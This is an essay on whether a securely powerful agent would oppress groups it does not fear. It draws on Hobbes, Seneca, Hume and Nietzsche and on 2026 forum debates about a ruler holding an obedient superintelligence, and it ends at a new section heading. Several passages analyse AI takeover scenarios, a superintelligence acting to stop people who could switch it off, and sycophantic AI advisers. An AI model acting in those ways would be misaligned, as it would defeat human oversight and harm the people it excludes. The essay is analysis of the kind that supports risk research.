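# Whether a sufficiently powerful agent would have reason to hate or oppress groups it does not fear

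## The argument that cruelty comes from fear, and its older forms

Political writers since antiquity have traced the cruelty of rulers to their fear. A tyrant kills and imprisons people because he expects someone to kill or depose him, and the killings make new enemies, whom he fears and kills in turn. If this account is right, a ruler whom nobody could threaten would have no reason to be cruel. This inference had little practical importance while every king had to sleep, trust his guards and grow old. It matters more now because some writers on artificial intelligence expect AI to make such a ruler possible. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey…* (2026), Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it disagreed about how the rest of humanity would fare under one. Critics of the inference reply that a ruler can harm people he does not fear, whether for their land, for a doctrine, for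 the pleasure of dominating them or merely because they are in the way.

A *powerful agent* is a person, small group or AI system that no one else can resist or remove. Its power is *secure* if it has no realistic prospect of losing that power or being harmed by rivals. A group is a *threat* if it can harm the agent or weaken its hold on power, and *fear* is the belief that such a threat exists. If that belief is false, the agent fears an *imagined threat*, such as a plot by people who have no means of carrying one out.

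*Oppression* is the lasting use of power to deny a group freedom, resources or safety. *Cruelty* is deliberately making others suffer, whether as a means or as an end, and *hatred* is wanting a group to suffer or disappear as an end in itself. An agent can oppress people without being cruel to them, and can be cruel to people it does not hate. The groups most at risk are *excluded groups*, meaning people or other beings whose welfare and consent the agent disregards.

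### The steps of the argument

The *fear argument* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rulers oppress mainly because they feel threatened.
2. Secure power removes threats.
3. Where there is no threat, cruelty gains the ruler nothing.
4. So an agent with secure power has no reason to oppress.

The first premise is a generalisation that past rulers oppressed people mainly out of fear. If fear lay behind nine in ten acts of oppression, removing it would still leave the tenth, so the premise shows only that a secure agent would have less reason to oppress than rulers have had so far. The conclusion that it would have no reason depends on the third premise, which is a claim about every possible gain from cruelty.

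The second premise covers only real threats, though it looks true by definition. A ruler who faces none may still be afraid. Hannah Arendt, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), thought that totalitarian terror reached its full extent only after real opposition was gone.

Most of the other objections concern the third premise. *Exploitation* is harming a group to obtain its labour, land or other resources. It can be profitable whether or not the group is dangerous, and if anything it is more profitable when the group is helpless. A defender can answer that a sufficiently rich agent would not need anyone's labour or land. That may be so, but this answer adds a premise about wealth to an argument that, as stated, is about security.

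Ideology can give a ruler a different reason to harm a group. If he believes that the group ought to convert, leave, or not exist, harming it may serve an aim he already has. This counts against the first premise as well as the third, to the extent that past rulers acted on such beliefs. Fear can still play a part, because many ideologies include the claim that the hated group is dangerous. A *dominance motive* is a wish to rank above others or have their obedience for its own sake, rather than for material gain. It contradicts the third premise even more directly, because an agent with this motive gains from other people's submission itself.

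*Indifference* differs from the other objections because someone who raises it can accept all three premises. An indifferent agent gives a group's welfare no weight, so it harms the group whenever harm is a by-product of something it wants or saves it trouble. It gains nothing from cruelty and has no interest in it. But the third premise covers only cruelty, while the conclusion is about oppression, so an indifferent agent could oppress a group even if all three premises are true.

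A rough piece of accounting shows how these objections relate. Let the value to an agent of some oppressive measure be

S + G + D − C − wH

where S is the safety that the measure buys, G the labour, land or other resources it brings in, and D whatever satisfaction the agent's ideology or taste for dominance finds in it. C is the cost of carrying the measure out, H is the harm to the group, and w is the weight the agent gives to that harm. Secure power sets S to zero, and this is the change that the fear argument describes. It also pushes C towards zero, since a large part of the cost of oppressing people has always been the chance that they will fight back, run away or find allies. Security therefore takes away one motive for oppression and one restraint on it, and which loss matters more depends on the remaining terms. If w is zero, a very small G or D is enough to make the measure worth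 taking. If w is even modestly above zero, and G and D are small, the agent will leave the group alone.

Having no reason to harm a group is different from having a reason to protect it. Suppose an agent wants to build a reservoir in a valley where people live. It has no quarrel with them, does not fear them, and would be just as content if they lived elsewhere. If it also gives their welfare no weight, it will flood the valley as soon as warning and moving them takes more effort than it wants to make. Even if every premise of the fear argument is true, the argument shows only that the agent lacks one sort of motive for harm. A reason to protect the group must come from something else, such as affection, principle, a promise or some use the agent has for the group. Present-day defenders of the argument tend to know this, and Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious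 advantages*, looks for that reason in ordinary human goodwill.

### A human ruler and an AI with its own goals

Two different kinds of agent could be in the position the argument describes, and its premises fit one better than the other. One is a human who controls an *obedient AI* (one that does what its controller intends, whatever the controller's values). The other is a *superintelligence* (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task) that acts on its own goals.

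The human ruler has human motives, so the record of earlier rulers is evidence about how he might behave, as is everything known about human pity and spite. He may have spent decades in dangerous competition before his power became secure, and the suspicions he formed then may persist after they become groundless. An obedient AI could truthfully tell him that nobody is plotting against him, but this would reassure him only if he asked and believed the answer. His security also depends on the AI remaining obedient, so he could still fear that it will stop obeying him. However, he very probably cares about some people, and caring a little about the rest would require almost no sacrifice.

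The first premise is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because it generalises from kings and dictators, and a superintelligence is built very differently. The fear argument can still apply in a more limited form. While people can switch the system off or build a rival to it, they threaten whatever goals it has, which gives it a reason to stop them. Once its power is secure, it no longer has that reason, and how it treats people depends on its goals. We cannot simply assume that those goals include resentment of human beings, a desire for their submission, or concern for them. The most pressing objection in this case is that the system may be indifferent to people, whereas with a human ruler ideology and the desire for dominance are at least as worrying as indifference.

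### Hobbes's three causes of quarrel

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave what is probably the oldest careful account of how far fear explains why people fight. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he named three causes of fighting when no common power keeps people in order. Competition makes them attack for gain, diffidence (by which he meant mistrust of one another) for safety, and glory for reputation, over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

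Hobbes's account of diffidence begins from equality. People differ in strength, but not by enough to make anyone safe, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", whether by a secret plot or by joining with others. Equal ability gives people equal hopes, so two people who want the same thing become enemies if they cannot both have it. Whoever plants a field or builds a good house must expect others to come in force and take it, along with his liberty or his life, and the taker then faces the same danger from others. It is therefore reasonable for each person to strike first, and to keep mastering others until no remaining power is great enough to endanger him. Even those who would be content with little must do the same, since they would not survive long by only defending themselves.

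Hobbes's reasoning already contains the fear argument in outline. An agent that conquers for the sake of safety has no further need to conquer once it is safe. But on Hobbes's account it reaches safety by subjecting everyone else, which the fear argument tends to pass over. Such an agent becomes harmless, if at all, only after it has done the most harm.

Security has no comparable effect on the other two causes of quarrel, competition and glory. An agent with secure power faces no one able to fight it over land, but it can still take the land. Great abundance might weaken its wish to do so, but an agent can be completely safe and still want more than it has. The pursuit of glory is partly defensive, because people punish slights to deter others, and an agent beyond challenge does not need to do that. But Hobbes also wrote of men who enjoy contemplating their own power in acts of conquest,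 which they pursue "farther than their security requires". In this report's terms, they have a dominance motive, and security leaves them free to act on it.

Seven chapters earlier, in a catalogue of the passions, Hobbes nearly reversed the fear argument. Pity, he wrote in *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, is grief at another's calamity, and it arises from imagining that the same calamity may befall oneself. People therefore pity a misfortune least when they think themselves least exposed to it. He defined cruelty as contempt for the calamity of others, or little sense of it, "proceeding from security of their own fortune". Cruelty in this sense is close to what is here called indifference, and it is caused by security, which is supposed to cure it. Hobbes added that he could not conceive of anyone enjoying another's great harm without some further end. So he worries that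 a secure ruler would stop noticing others' suffering, but he gives no support to the idea that such a ruler would torture for fun.

The psychology behind this is open to doubt. People pity the victims of misfortunes they know they will never suffer, as adults pity abandoned infants, and someone who has been through a calamity and is now safe from it may pity its victims more than others do. But if Hobbes was even partly right, security both removes S and lowers w in the accounting above, so a defender of the fear argument cannot assume that the agent will care about others as much once it is secure.

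### Seneca and Montaigne on the frightened tyrant

The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote *On Clemency* in AD 55 or 56 for the emperor Nero, his former pupil, who was about eighteen and held the power of life and death over the Roman Empire. The treatise describes how a tyrant becomes trapped in his own cruelty. People hate him because he frightens them, and he tries to protect himself from their hatred by frightening them more. He cannot rely on his guards, since he has trained them in treachery and killing, and he cannot turn back, because "crimes must be safeguarded by fresh crimes". A mild king with the same title and army needs none of this and keeps his guards only for decoration.

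Seneca's main evidence is Nero's ancestor Augustus. As a young man fighting for a share of power, Augustus took part in the proscriptions, the published lists of citizens whom anyone was allowed to kill. When he was past sixty and long established, he learned that Lucius Cinna planned to murder him at a sacrifice. His wife Livia pointed out that executing conspirators had not stopped new plots, and advised him to try mercy. Augustus lectured Cinna, pardoned him and later made him consul, and according to Seneca nobody ever plotted against him again. The fear argument would predict this change in Augustus's behavior as he became more secure. But he had also grown older and more experienced, and Seneca was unimpressed by his later mildness, which he attributed to being tired of cruelty.

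The story's case for mercy is that it keeps a ruler safe, and Seneca argues the same way in most of the treatise. He says that cruelty multiplies a king's enemies, that the families of the dead take their places, and that a king cannot be safe where nothing is safe from him. This advice works for a ruler whose subjects can still kill him, but has much less force when they cannot. Seneca seems to have seen the difficulty, because he briefly considers a tyrant who can be cruel in safety. He has no prudential argument left for such a man, so he appeals to the wretchedness of the kingdom and the misery of a life spent delighting in chains and slaughter. That appeal will move a ruler only if he cares about these things.

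In one chapter Seneca does argue from strength. Vengeance, he says, either compensates the injured party or protects him from further injury. A prince is too rich to need the compensation and too obviously powerful to need the protection, so he can let an injury pass. This anticipates the third premise of the fear argument by some nineteen centuries. It is persuasive, but it applies only to revenge, and a ruler who takes a people's land is not avenging anything. Seneca's reason for sparing the lowly is also unsettling. He says a prince should disdain to punish some people, as he would avoid touching "little insects which defile your hands when you crush them". A group that is safe only because a ruler considers it beneath his notice will lose that safety once it gets in his way.

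Seneca also believed that some tyrants were not afraid. He wrote that tyrants enjoy cruelty whereas kings resort to it only when they must, that the habit grows until killing becomes a pleasure in itself, and that a tyrant comes to think burning houses and ploughing up ancient cities is a sign of power. In the second book he considers the objection that some men kill strangers for the sake of killing, without wanting to rob them or avenge an injury. He calls this ferocity or madness and reserves the word "cruelty" for excess in punishing. This definition excludes fearless killers from his theory, so they don't count against it. The treatise praises Nero for never having shed a citizen's blood, but in AD 65 he ordered Seneca to kill himself, after a real conspiracy had given him reason to be afraid.

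Michel de Montaigne, writing during the French wars of religion, argued in *Cowardice, Mother of Cruelty* that "only the solicitude for their own safety" makes tyrants so bloody. Because they are cowardly, they see no way to be secure except to exterminate everyone who might hurt them. His example is Philip of Macedon, who had put many men to death and grew so afraid of their families that he resolved to seize the victims' children and kill them too, a few at a time. Brave people, Montaigne argues, fight only against resistance and stop once the enemy is at their mercy. He attributes most massacres after a victory to camp followers who kept out of the battle and want a share in it afterwards.

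The same essay contains a distinction that weakens its thesis. Montaigne observes that killing a man is a poor revenge, because an avenger wants his victim to feel it and repent, and the dead do neither. Killing is a precaution, taken out of fear. But he then describes tyrants who devise slow deaths so that they will have "leisure to taste their vengeance". Someone who fears an enemy has reason to kill him quickly. Montaigne reports that the emperor Mohammed had the lords of Epirus flayed piecemeal over fifteen days, and keeping helpless prisoners alive that long gave him no further protection from them. The torture might still frighten others into obedience, which would fit the fear argument, but Montaigne describes it as something the torturers enjoyed. In an earlier essay, *On Cruelty*, he wrote that he could hardly believe, until he saw it in the civil wars of his own time, that people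 would torture others without enmity or profit, only for the spectacle.

### Nietzsche's birds of prey

Seneca and Montaigne both use animals to illustrate the mercy of the strong. Seneca writes that lions and elephants walk past those they have struck down, and Montaigne quotes Ovid on wolves and bears, baser beasts that attack the dying. The comparison works for defeated opponents but not for prey, and Friedrich Nietzsche based a fable on this difference.

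In the first essay of *The Genealogy of Morals* (1887), Nietzsche imagines lambs who resent the great birds of prey that carry them off. The lambs conclude that the birds are evil and that whatever least resembles a bird of prey must be good. The birds say they bear the lambs no grudge and even love them, because ["nothing is more delicious than a tender lamb"](#).

Nietzsche was mocking the morality of the lambs, not proposing a theory of government, but his fable separates hatred from harm, which the fear argument treats as one. Only the lambs feel hatred. The birds are secure and friendly, and they eat the lambs anyway. A sufficiently powerful agent could likewise harm the groups beneath it without hating them.

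A passage in the second essay is much more favourable to the fear argument. Nietzsche argues that as a community grows stronger, it takes the offences of individuals less seriously, because they no longer endanger the whole, and its penal law softens. When the community weakens or comes under threat, the harsher punishments return. He compares it to a creditor who becomes more humane as he becomes richer, and imagines a society so conscious of its power that it could let offenders go unpunished, because what he calls its parasites would not matter to it.

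That luxury spares the community's own wrongdoers from punishment, which was originally a response to danger. But earlier in the same book, Nietzsche describes nobles who are considerate and self-controlled among their equals and who murder, burn and rape outsiders with an easy conscience. He also holds that creditors once accepted a debtor's pain as payment because it is a pleasure to use power freely on someone powerless, and that the pleasure is greater the lower the creditor's own rank. The claim about rank gives some support to the argument that cruelty comes from fear, since it makes cruelty partly a compensation for weakness, but the nobles have no weakness to compensate for when they attack outsiders.

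### Hume's creatures who cannot resist

David Hume put the case with the fear taken out entirely. In the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) he supposes a species living among human beings, rational but so much weaker in body and mind that its members are ["incapable of all resistance"]

 and could never make anyone feel their resentment, however great the provocation. Hume concluded that humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain them at all. The creatures could own nothing against the will of their masters, and would keep whatever they had only by permission.

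Hume reaches this conclusion because he sees the rules of property and promise-keeping as conventions, which people adopt and maintain because everyone does better under them. Each party restrains itself because it needs the others to do the same. If one side could take what it liked without inconvenience, the rules would do nothing for it, so they would never arise. Compassion would survive because it is a feeling and doesn't depend on such a bargain. In the accounting above, w is the only protection Hume's creatures have.

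Hume then gives real examples. He writes that animals are plainly in this position, and he leaves it to others to decide how far they reason. Europeans were so much more powerful than the native peoples of America that they were tempted to imagine themselves in the same relation to them, and they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". In many countries men had reduced women to a similar slavery, although Hume thought that women could usually win a share of rights through charm and persuasion.

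The American example counts against his assurance that humanity would restrain the strong where justice did not, since by his own account the colonists abandoned both. A defender of the fear argument can fairly object that the colonists were neither secure nor satisfied, because Native Americans fought back, often successfully, and the colonists wanted their land. The example therefore cannot show what an agent with no fears and no wants would do, but it does show that people did not become gentle just because they believed they were far stronger than others.

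Contractarians, who derive moral rules from what self-interested parties would agree to, have mostly accepted Hume's result. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), argued that it is rational to accept constraints on one's conduct when mutual constraint leaves each party better off, and he acknowledged that this places animals and people with severe congenital disabilities outside morality. He also argued that the strong should not first plunder people whose willing cooperation they want, because the weaker side has no reason to keep a coerced bargain once the coercion stops. This gives a ruler who needs cooperation a good reason for restraint, but it gives none to an agent that doesn't need cooperation or that can coerce forever without loss to itself.

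Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), rejected the idea that justice exists for the mutual advantage of rough equals. She argued that such a view fails those who most need justice, among them disabled people, the citizens of poor countries and other animals. She based their claims instead on each creature's dignity and on what it needs to flourish, neither of which depends on being able to retaliate or offer something in return. On her view, someone who robs Hume's creatures is unjust to them as well as unkind.

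Nussbaum's reply and Gauthier's partly concern different senses of "reason". Nussbaum describes what the strong owe to the weak, whatever the strong want. Gauthier asks what an agent has reason to do given its existing aims, and the fear argument is a prediction about reasons in his sense. One can agree with Nussbaum that the creatures have a claim to their possessions and still not know whether the agent that holds power over them would honour it. Nussbaum did not think that having a claim was enough to get it honoured. For that she relied on people's capacity to learn compassion and to care about justice for its own sake.

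## The 2026 debate on a ruler with an obedient superintelligence

Only their masters' compassion protected Hume's creatures. In the summer of 2026, two writers on the forum LessWrong set out side by side their views on whether compassion would protect humanity from a person who controlled an obedient superintelligence. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, thinks it would probably be enough, and that such a person would grow kinder with time. The other writer, cousin_it, expects the same person to mistreat most people or discard them.

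The two debaters had argued before in comment threads. For the debate, each wrote a statement, sent it to the other privately, and then revised it to stand up better against the other's. They repeated this unusual procedure for about ten rounds over roughly a month, until both were willing to stop, and published while still disagreeing. The effect is clear in cousin_it's statement, which addresses objections to its historical examples almost as soon as it gives them.

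As they exchanged drafts, Herd noticed that he and cousin_it were partly answering different questions. Herd was warning against giving everybody an AI capable of seizing the world, while cousin_it was warning against putting an elite in charge of the technology. Both men consider both outcomes bad, and would prefer that nobody build superintelligence or that it follow human morality instead of one person's orders. Herd still compares the two outcomes because he thinks developers may well make superintelligence obedient before they can make it moral, which could leave no other options.

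Herd worries that if AI that can invent weapons or build a stronger AI is widely distributed, whoever attacks first will have the advantage. Defences would have to work against every kind of attack, and watching everyone closely enough to prevent one would create the concentration of power that distribution is meant to avoid. cousin_it answers that defences improve along with weapons, so someone else's AI can cure a virus made in a basement. cousin_it also argues that spreading power to the people it affects has usually helped, as when famines stopped in India after independence. Even if Herd is right, a single ruler is only the lesser evil, and we still don't know how that ruler would treat people.

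### Why Herd thinks security would improve a ruler

Herd first discounts most of the historical evidence. No past ruler could prevent his own death, and many expected that if they fell, their enemies would torture them and their families. Gaining power increased the danger because it attracted more rivals. Herd grants that power and bad conduct have gone together so far, but he blames the competition that has always come with power. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence that had no equal would be the first to hold such power without facing that competition.

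If no ruler has ever been secure, the historical record can't show whether security corrupts people or improves them, so this point helps Herd's case less than it may seem to. He therefore turns to psychology. He thinks most people are ethically flexible, meaning that their conduct, and over the years their character, depends largely on the circumstances they believe they are in. Competition makes them defensive, and safety lets them stop being defensive. Secure power is about as safe as circumstances can get, so it should bring out the best in whoever holds it and, after long enough, improve their character. He concludes that "secure power probably purifies". He describes the support from the psychological literature as indirect, which seems right, because the safe and contented people whom psychologists can study live among others who can reproach them, leave them or call the police.

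Herd also uses "purify" in two senses. Sometimes he means that the ruler becomes kinder. Elsewhere he means that long reflection makes a person's beliefs and values more coherent, which is very good or very bad depending on whether they are good on balance. The claim about coherence is easier to believe, but coherence would also help a half-hearted tyrant become more thorough.

Herd's main historical example is the last period of Russian serfdom, which he says he knows about only from asking AI models. On his account, the nobles exploited their serfs for labour and taxes but seldom tormented them for pleasure, and some of the worst treatment came from nobles who were close to ruin. The nobles cared about their serfs a little, but not enough to accept the cost of treating them decently. A ruler with superintelligent machines would face no such trade-off. He could make all his subjects richer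 than kings by giving an order, using resources he could never use himself. Herd's argument is therefore wider than the fear argument. In the accounting above, he relies on abundance to remove G, the material gain from oppression, just as security removes S.

Finally, Herd expects honest advice to correct a ruler's mistakes. He attributes much of the death toll of past dictatorships to ignorance and mismanagement, which flattering subordinates made worse. He thinks a superintelligence competent enough to be useful would flatter the ruler only if asked to, and the ruler would remember asking, whereas ordinary self-deception works because people don't notice it. Critics would still call the ruler a tyrant and a buffoon, and eventually he would ask the machine whether they had a point. Herd imagines this continuing for centuries and doubts that many people could hold a grudge that long. He expects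 most rulers to end near what he calls libertarian utilitarianism, letting others live freely and helping them to be happy while reserving plenty of resources for their own projects.

On this basis Herd puts the chance of a good or very good long-run outcome under one ruler at 90–99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%. His condition is that the ruler be "basically good", meaning that he wishes others more good than ill. Herd believes that the vast majority of people meet this condition, including most of those whom others class as psychopaths. He would still prefer a small cooperative group to a single ruler, since averaging several people's wishes makes a sadist less likely to get his way.

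These figures don't come from a model, and Herd admits that his guesses are unreliable. The two ranges also add up to 100 per cent, which leaves almost no room for a ruler who bears people no ill will but still leaves them badly off. Yet Herd's list of risks includes several such rulers: a decent person who never accepts that conscious AIs matter morally, someone who wants an empty universe for the solitude, and someone who wants endless brutal competition between unenhanced humans. The figures describe the eventual outcome, but Herd allows that the transition could be rough, and anyone who dies during it would not benefit from the ruler's later improvement.

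### cousin_it's replies

cousin_it does not accept that history has so little to teach. A ruler with AI would have more power over his subjects than anyone before him, but large imbalances of power are not new, and subjects have usually fared worse as power became more absolute and less accountable. cousin_it's best evidence compares one ruler's treatment of different groups: Leopold II was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. This is a clever comparison, because it holds the man and his fears constant. It does not hold his gains constant. Herd replies that Leopold was after rubber, and that a ruler with superintelligent machines would not need to take rubber from anyone.

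cousin_it anticipates this reply and cites the early United States, which did not need Native Americans for their labour but still treated them terribly. Because it did want their land, he then turns to a ruler with so much land and other wealth that he can easily spare some for his favourite creatures. Existing people might not be his favourites. He could create new beings more to his taste, or keep some people and discard the rest, and nobody could appeal. Herd has more trouble with this example than with the historical ones, because the ruler meets all of Herd's conditions by being secure, rich and affectionate, but directs his affection to someone else.

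A ruler who does care about the people who already exist may still want to improve them according to his religion or ideology. cousin_it mentions conversion therapy for gay people and the New Soviet Man, the selfless citizen whom Soviet ideologists hoped to produce. Herd expects a basically good ruler to see that controlling how others think is wrong. But a ruler who sincerely believes that conversion therapy saves its patients will insist on it more firmly the more he cares about them. He has the sign of H wrong, so a larger w makes him more dangerous.

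Herd relies on an honest AI adviser to correct errors of this kind, but cousin_it doubts that a ruler would tolerate one. He argues that rulers have always wanted yes-men, and cites the US government's demand that the AI company Anthropic not restrict the government's use of its technology. A ruler with a flattering AI could lose touch with reality and come to see other people as less important or less real. Herd thinks that asking for flattery would be a weakness, and unlikely in the sort of person who seizes control. But he concedes in a note to the same essay that people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that this will lead them to tell their AI to be sycophantic. If so, his safeguard is likely to fail for the rulers who most need it.

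The last reply concerns competition among several rulers. Resources that one ruler uses to help ordinary people can't be used against the others, so the winners will tend to be those who care least about ordinary people. Herd agrees that competition has this effect, and treats it as a reason to prefer a single ruler. Rulers who can still lose to each other are not secure, but a ruler who becomes secure may have done so by winning this kind of competition.

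In the comments, the two traced much of their disagreement to scarcity. cousin_it thinks that competition can use up any amount of wealth, and that anyone who refuses to spend theirs on competing gets taken over, so abundance would never arrive. Herd found this clarifying and said that without abundance he too would expect leaders to take most of the wealth and leave little for others, but that with abundance even the small remainder would be enormous. cousin_it conceded that a single powerful and benevolent ruler might bring about real abundance. In the case of a single secure ruler, then, they disagree mainly about whether the ruler would be benevolent.

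### What a little goodwill is worth

Herd's claim that generosity becomes almost free is easy to put into numbers, and the result depends on something neither debater spelled out. Suppose a ruler has a yearly income R, gives x of it to everyone else and keeps the rest. Suppose also that each doubling of what he keeps pleases him as much as the last one did, so that his satisfaction rises with the logarithm of his resources. He looks at other people's resources in the same way but gives them a small weight w. He then chooses x to maximise

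ln(R − x) + w ln(x)

He gives until one more unit is worth as much to him kept as given away, which happens when w/x = 1/(R − x). Solving for x gives x = R × w/(1 + w), so he gives away the same share, w/(1 + w), however rich he is.

If w = 0.01 and one unit keeps one person in comfort for a year, a ruler with an income of a trillion units gives away just under 1% of it, or 9.9 billion units. That is about 1.24 units for each of eight billion people, enough to keep everyone comfortable. If his income grows a millionfold, each person gets about 1.24 million units. This is the future Herd has in mind, and the ruler needs to care only a hundredth as much about all of humanity together as he does about himself.

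Now suppose that the ruler's own satisfaction is linear, so that the trillionth unit pleases him as much as the first. He maximises (R − x) + w ln(x), which peaks where w/x = 1, so he gives away exactly w units however large R is. (Here w is an amount of resources, so it can't be compared with the 0.01 above.) To compare the two rulers fairly, suppose this one also starts by giving 9.9 billion units out of a trillion. When his income has grown a millionfold, he still gives 9.9 billion, now about a hundred-millionth of what he has. People are no poorer than before, but they get none of the new wealth. If the original gift was too small to live on, growth would never make it enough.

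Which formula fits depends on what the ruler wants. One person's desire for houses and yachts is limited, which favours Herd's argument. A project that can always use more resources, such as filling the galaxy with monuments or copies of himself, is closer to linear. So is an arms race, in which every unit of resources adds to his strength. Herd expects rulers to have pet projects but does not explain why those projects would stop needing more resources.

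If w is zero, the group gets nothing at any level of R, so making an indifferent ruler richer or safer does not help a group he excludes. If w is slightly negative, the ruler wants the group to suffer, and hurting it costs him as little as kindness cost the first ruler. With a weight of −0.01, the logarithmic ruler spends just under 1% of his income on hurting people, if money buys suffering at the same diminishing rate as it buys comfort.

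Herd's condition that goodwill outweigh ill will is a problematic test because most people feel differently about different groups. If the logarithmic ruler puts a weight of 0.01 on his compatriots, zero on foreigners and −0.001 on a minority he detests, his goodwill exceeds his ill will ten to one, so he counts as basically good. He spends about 0.99% of his income on his compatriots' comfort, nothing on foreigners, and about 0.1% on the minority's suffering. At the larger income, he spends nearly a thousand trillion units a year on that suffering. We can learn something about the average outcome by adding up his feelings, but none of these groups experiences that average.

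Herd can reply that the weights would change. If the ruler detests the minority because he once feared it, the feeling may fade when the danger is gone, and the fear argument would then be right about that group. But the hatred would have to fade before he acted on it, because he could not undo killing them.

### Status, comfort and sadism

A reader of the debate pointed out that many people who are already physically safe still worry about what others think of them, and suggested that a dictator might reshape the culture to keep its opinion of him high. Herd called this a good point, but answered that social anxiety is far milder than expecting torture after a coup. He added that this anxiety partly works in everyone's favour, since the simplest way to be well liked is to give people what they want. He acknowledged, however, that the ruler could have his AI make everyone admire him, and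 that being horrible wins status with some crowds.

The answer works best for a ruler who wants affection. A ruler who wants dominance may instead want distance from his subjects, which shrinks if he makes them rich and free. Herd treats the wish for power or dominance as largely separate from goodwill, so a person could have plenty of goodwill and still insist that everyone kneel. Herd lists such a demand for adulation among the risks but considers it a minor drawback in an otherwise excellent world, which might be right if the ruler demanded nothing more.

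Another commenter disputed the idea that comfort improves people, arguing that moral progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant emotions, which people rarely seek out. Someone with unlimited entertainment has little to push him to examine himself. The commenter imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and matures only if he asks to, and saw no reason to expect him to become a good adult. The AI's own slant would also matter, since it could truthfully tell the ruler that he would be more fulfilled as a Confucian or a Christian, and steer him that way instead of towards Herd's libertarian utilitarianism.

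The same commenter read Herd as assuming some small, constant chance ε each day that the ruler makes the wish that sets a good future in motion. If ε is one in ten thousand, the ruler has about a 97% chance of making the wish within a century, and given long enough he is almost certain to make it. But he might first do something that closes off the possibility, such as altering his own mind or killing the people concerned. If the daily chance of that is δ, the good wish comes first with probability ε/(ε + δ). With δ at two in ten thousand, the probability is one in three, and more time does not improve it. Herd's argument from centuries of reflection therefore requires δ to be much smaller than ε. Herd argues that a ruler would not bind himself in advance, because that means giving up freedom, but people also close off options by accident and in anger.

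In his answer, Herd conceded a good deal. He said he did not expect anyone's values to change, and argued that an average person's present values, backed by enough power and intelligence, would already produce good things, because the ruler need only tell the AI to make life better for people. This argument is simpler than the one in his essay and probably stronger, because it doesn't rely on the claim that security improves character. But it depends entirely on the ruler's goodwill at the start and on whom that goodwill includes.

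A third commenter distrusted the good people themselves. The commenter said that a world they ran would have no torture, only "incentives" for bad people to reform, and that if the incentives made those people's lives hell, the good people would call it the bad people's free choice. Herd replied that the incentives need not be negative, since better behaviour could bring more enjoyment, and that he wasn't sure anyone should be designing incentives to change people. The commenter took the first point as an example of the problem, because Herd had already begun to put the demand in nicer words. The exchange was bad-tempered, but the commenter described how people could be cruel without fear or sadism if they were confident that their victims deserved it.

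Herd estimates from his reading on malevolent personalities that less than 1% of people, and perhaps much less, are sadistic towards most other beings. But such people are overrepresented in positions of power, which is why he considers obedient superintelligence far from a safe bet. If the true figure were 1%, and sadists were ten times as common among those able to seize control, the chance of getting one would be about 10%, the top of his range. His estimate also leaves out people who are warm towards their own side and vindictive towards everyone else. Critics of views like Herd's have made this objection in other forum discussions. The usual reply is the hope that a ruler's moral circle would widen over time, but it could also shrink as he grew used to treating people as toys.

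### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) is a rough note by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. He compares a human ruler with an AI that took power for itself, and leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad.

Davidson first compares how people and AIs are trained. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still does. Developers reward AI models for being considerate and can monitor them more closely than anyone monitors a human being, and Davidson found the models of early 2025 much kinder and more honest than people. But the relevant comparison is between an AI and a person who would seize the world, since typical ones would not. If an AI did so, its training would have gone badly wrong. Davidson thinks the failure might be limited, with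 developers giving the system decent goals and failing only to make it defer to people. A person who seized the world would probably be more narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic than most people, traits that psychologists call the dark triad.

Davidson concedes a point close to the fear argument. Such people often treat others badly as a means to something else, and someone who already leads the world amid abundance has less need to, so he might behave more morally once he has cemented his power. This does not apply to sadism or revenge, which people pursue for their own sake. Davidson thinks both are more likely in a human than in an AI, even one with goals strange to us.

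He also gives reasons to doubt his conclusion. Developers may come to do most of their training on automated tasks, which reward productivity rather than kindness, and an AI with the resulting drives might use the future for something of little value to people. One commenter on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* went further, arguing that an AI with unintended goals could easily cause human extinction, whereas almost no competent person wants that. The commenter reasoned that, beyond their physical needs, people mostly want things from other people, such as unconditional love or fearful submission, and so need them alive. A second commenter replied that no human has yet been able to do without others, and that conquerors spared their followers because they needed them. In this commenter's view, a Hitler without that need might kill more than 95% of humanity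 and replace them with AIs, which could be funnier, friendlier and harder-working than any human companion. cousin_it raised a less extreme version of this worry, about favourite creatures, a year and a half later.

The commenters also disagreed about how far a bad ruler's influence would extend. One doubted that dictators have strong preferences about other galaxies, and so expected conditions to be worst near the ruler and fairly good far away. This view assumes, as the logarithmic formula does, that the ruler's interests stop somewhere. Others pointed out that many people hold ugly views about how everyone ought to live, and that a ruler who wanted to survive as long as possible would always have a use for more matter, and would send machines to collect it from far away and leave no one there to waste it.

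Several people thought a human takeover would be easier to recover from than an AI takeover, because humans die and change their minds. A ruler with a superintelligence could ask it to keep him alive, and might also ask it to keep him from changing his mind. Still, he would start out with a human attachment to other people, which an AI might lack.

How much this debate matters in practice depends partly on how likely a human takeover is. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), the forum author nonplus put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate, which Forethought's newsletter carried in November, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, so the overall probability of such a takeover also depends on how likely those two conditions are. The ranges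 around the estimate are wide, and the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because, as nonplus argues, the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. So the people most likely to gain secure power are those who already hold power that others contest.

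## Stalin's Great Terror and the study of repression

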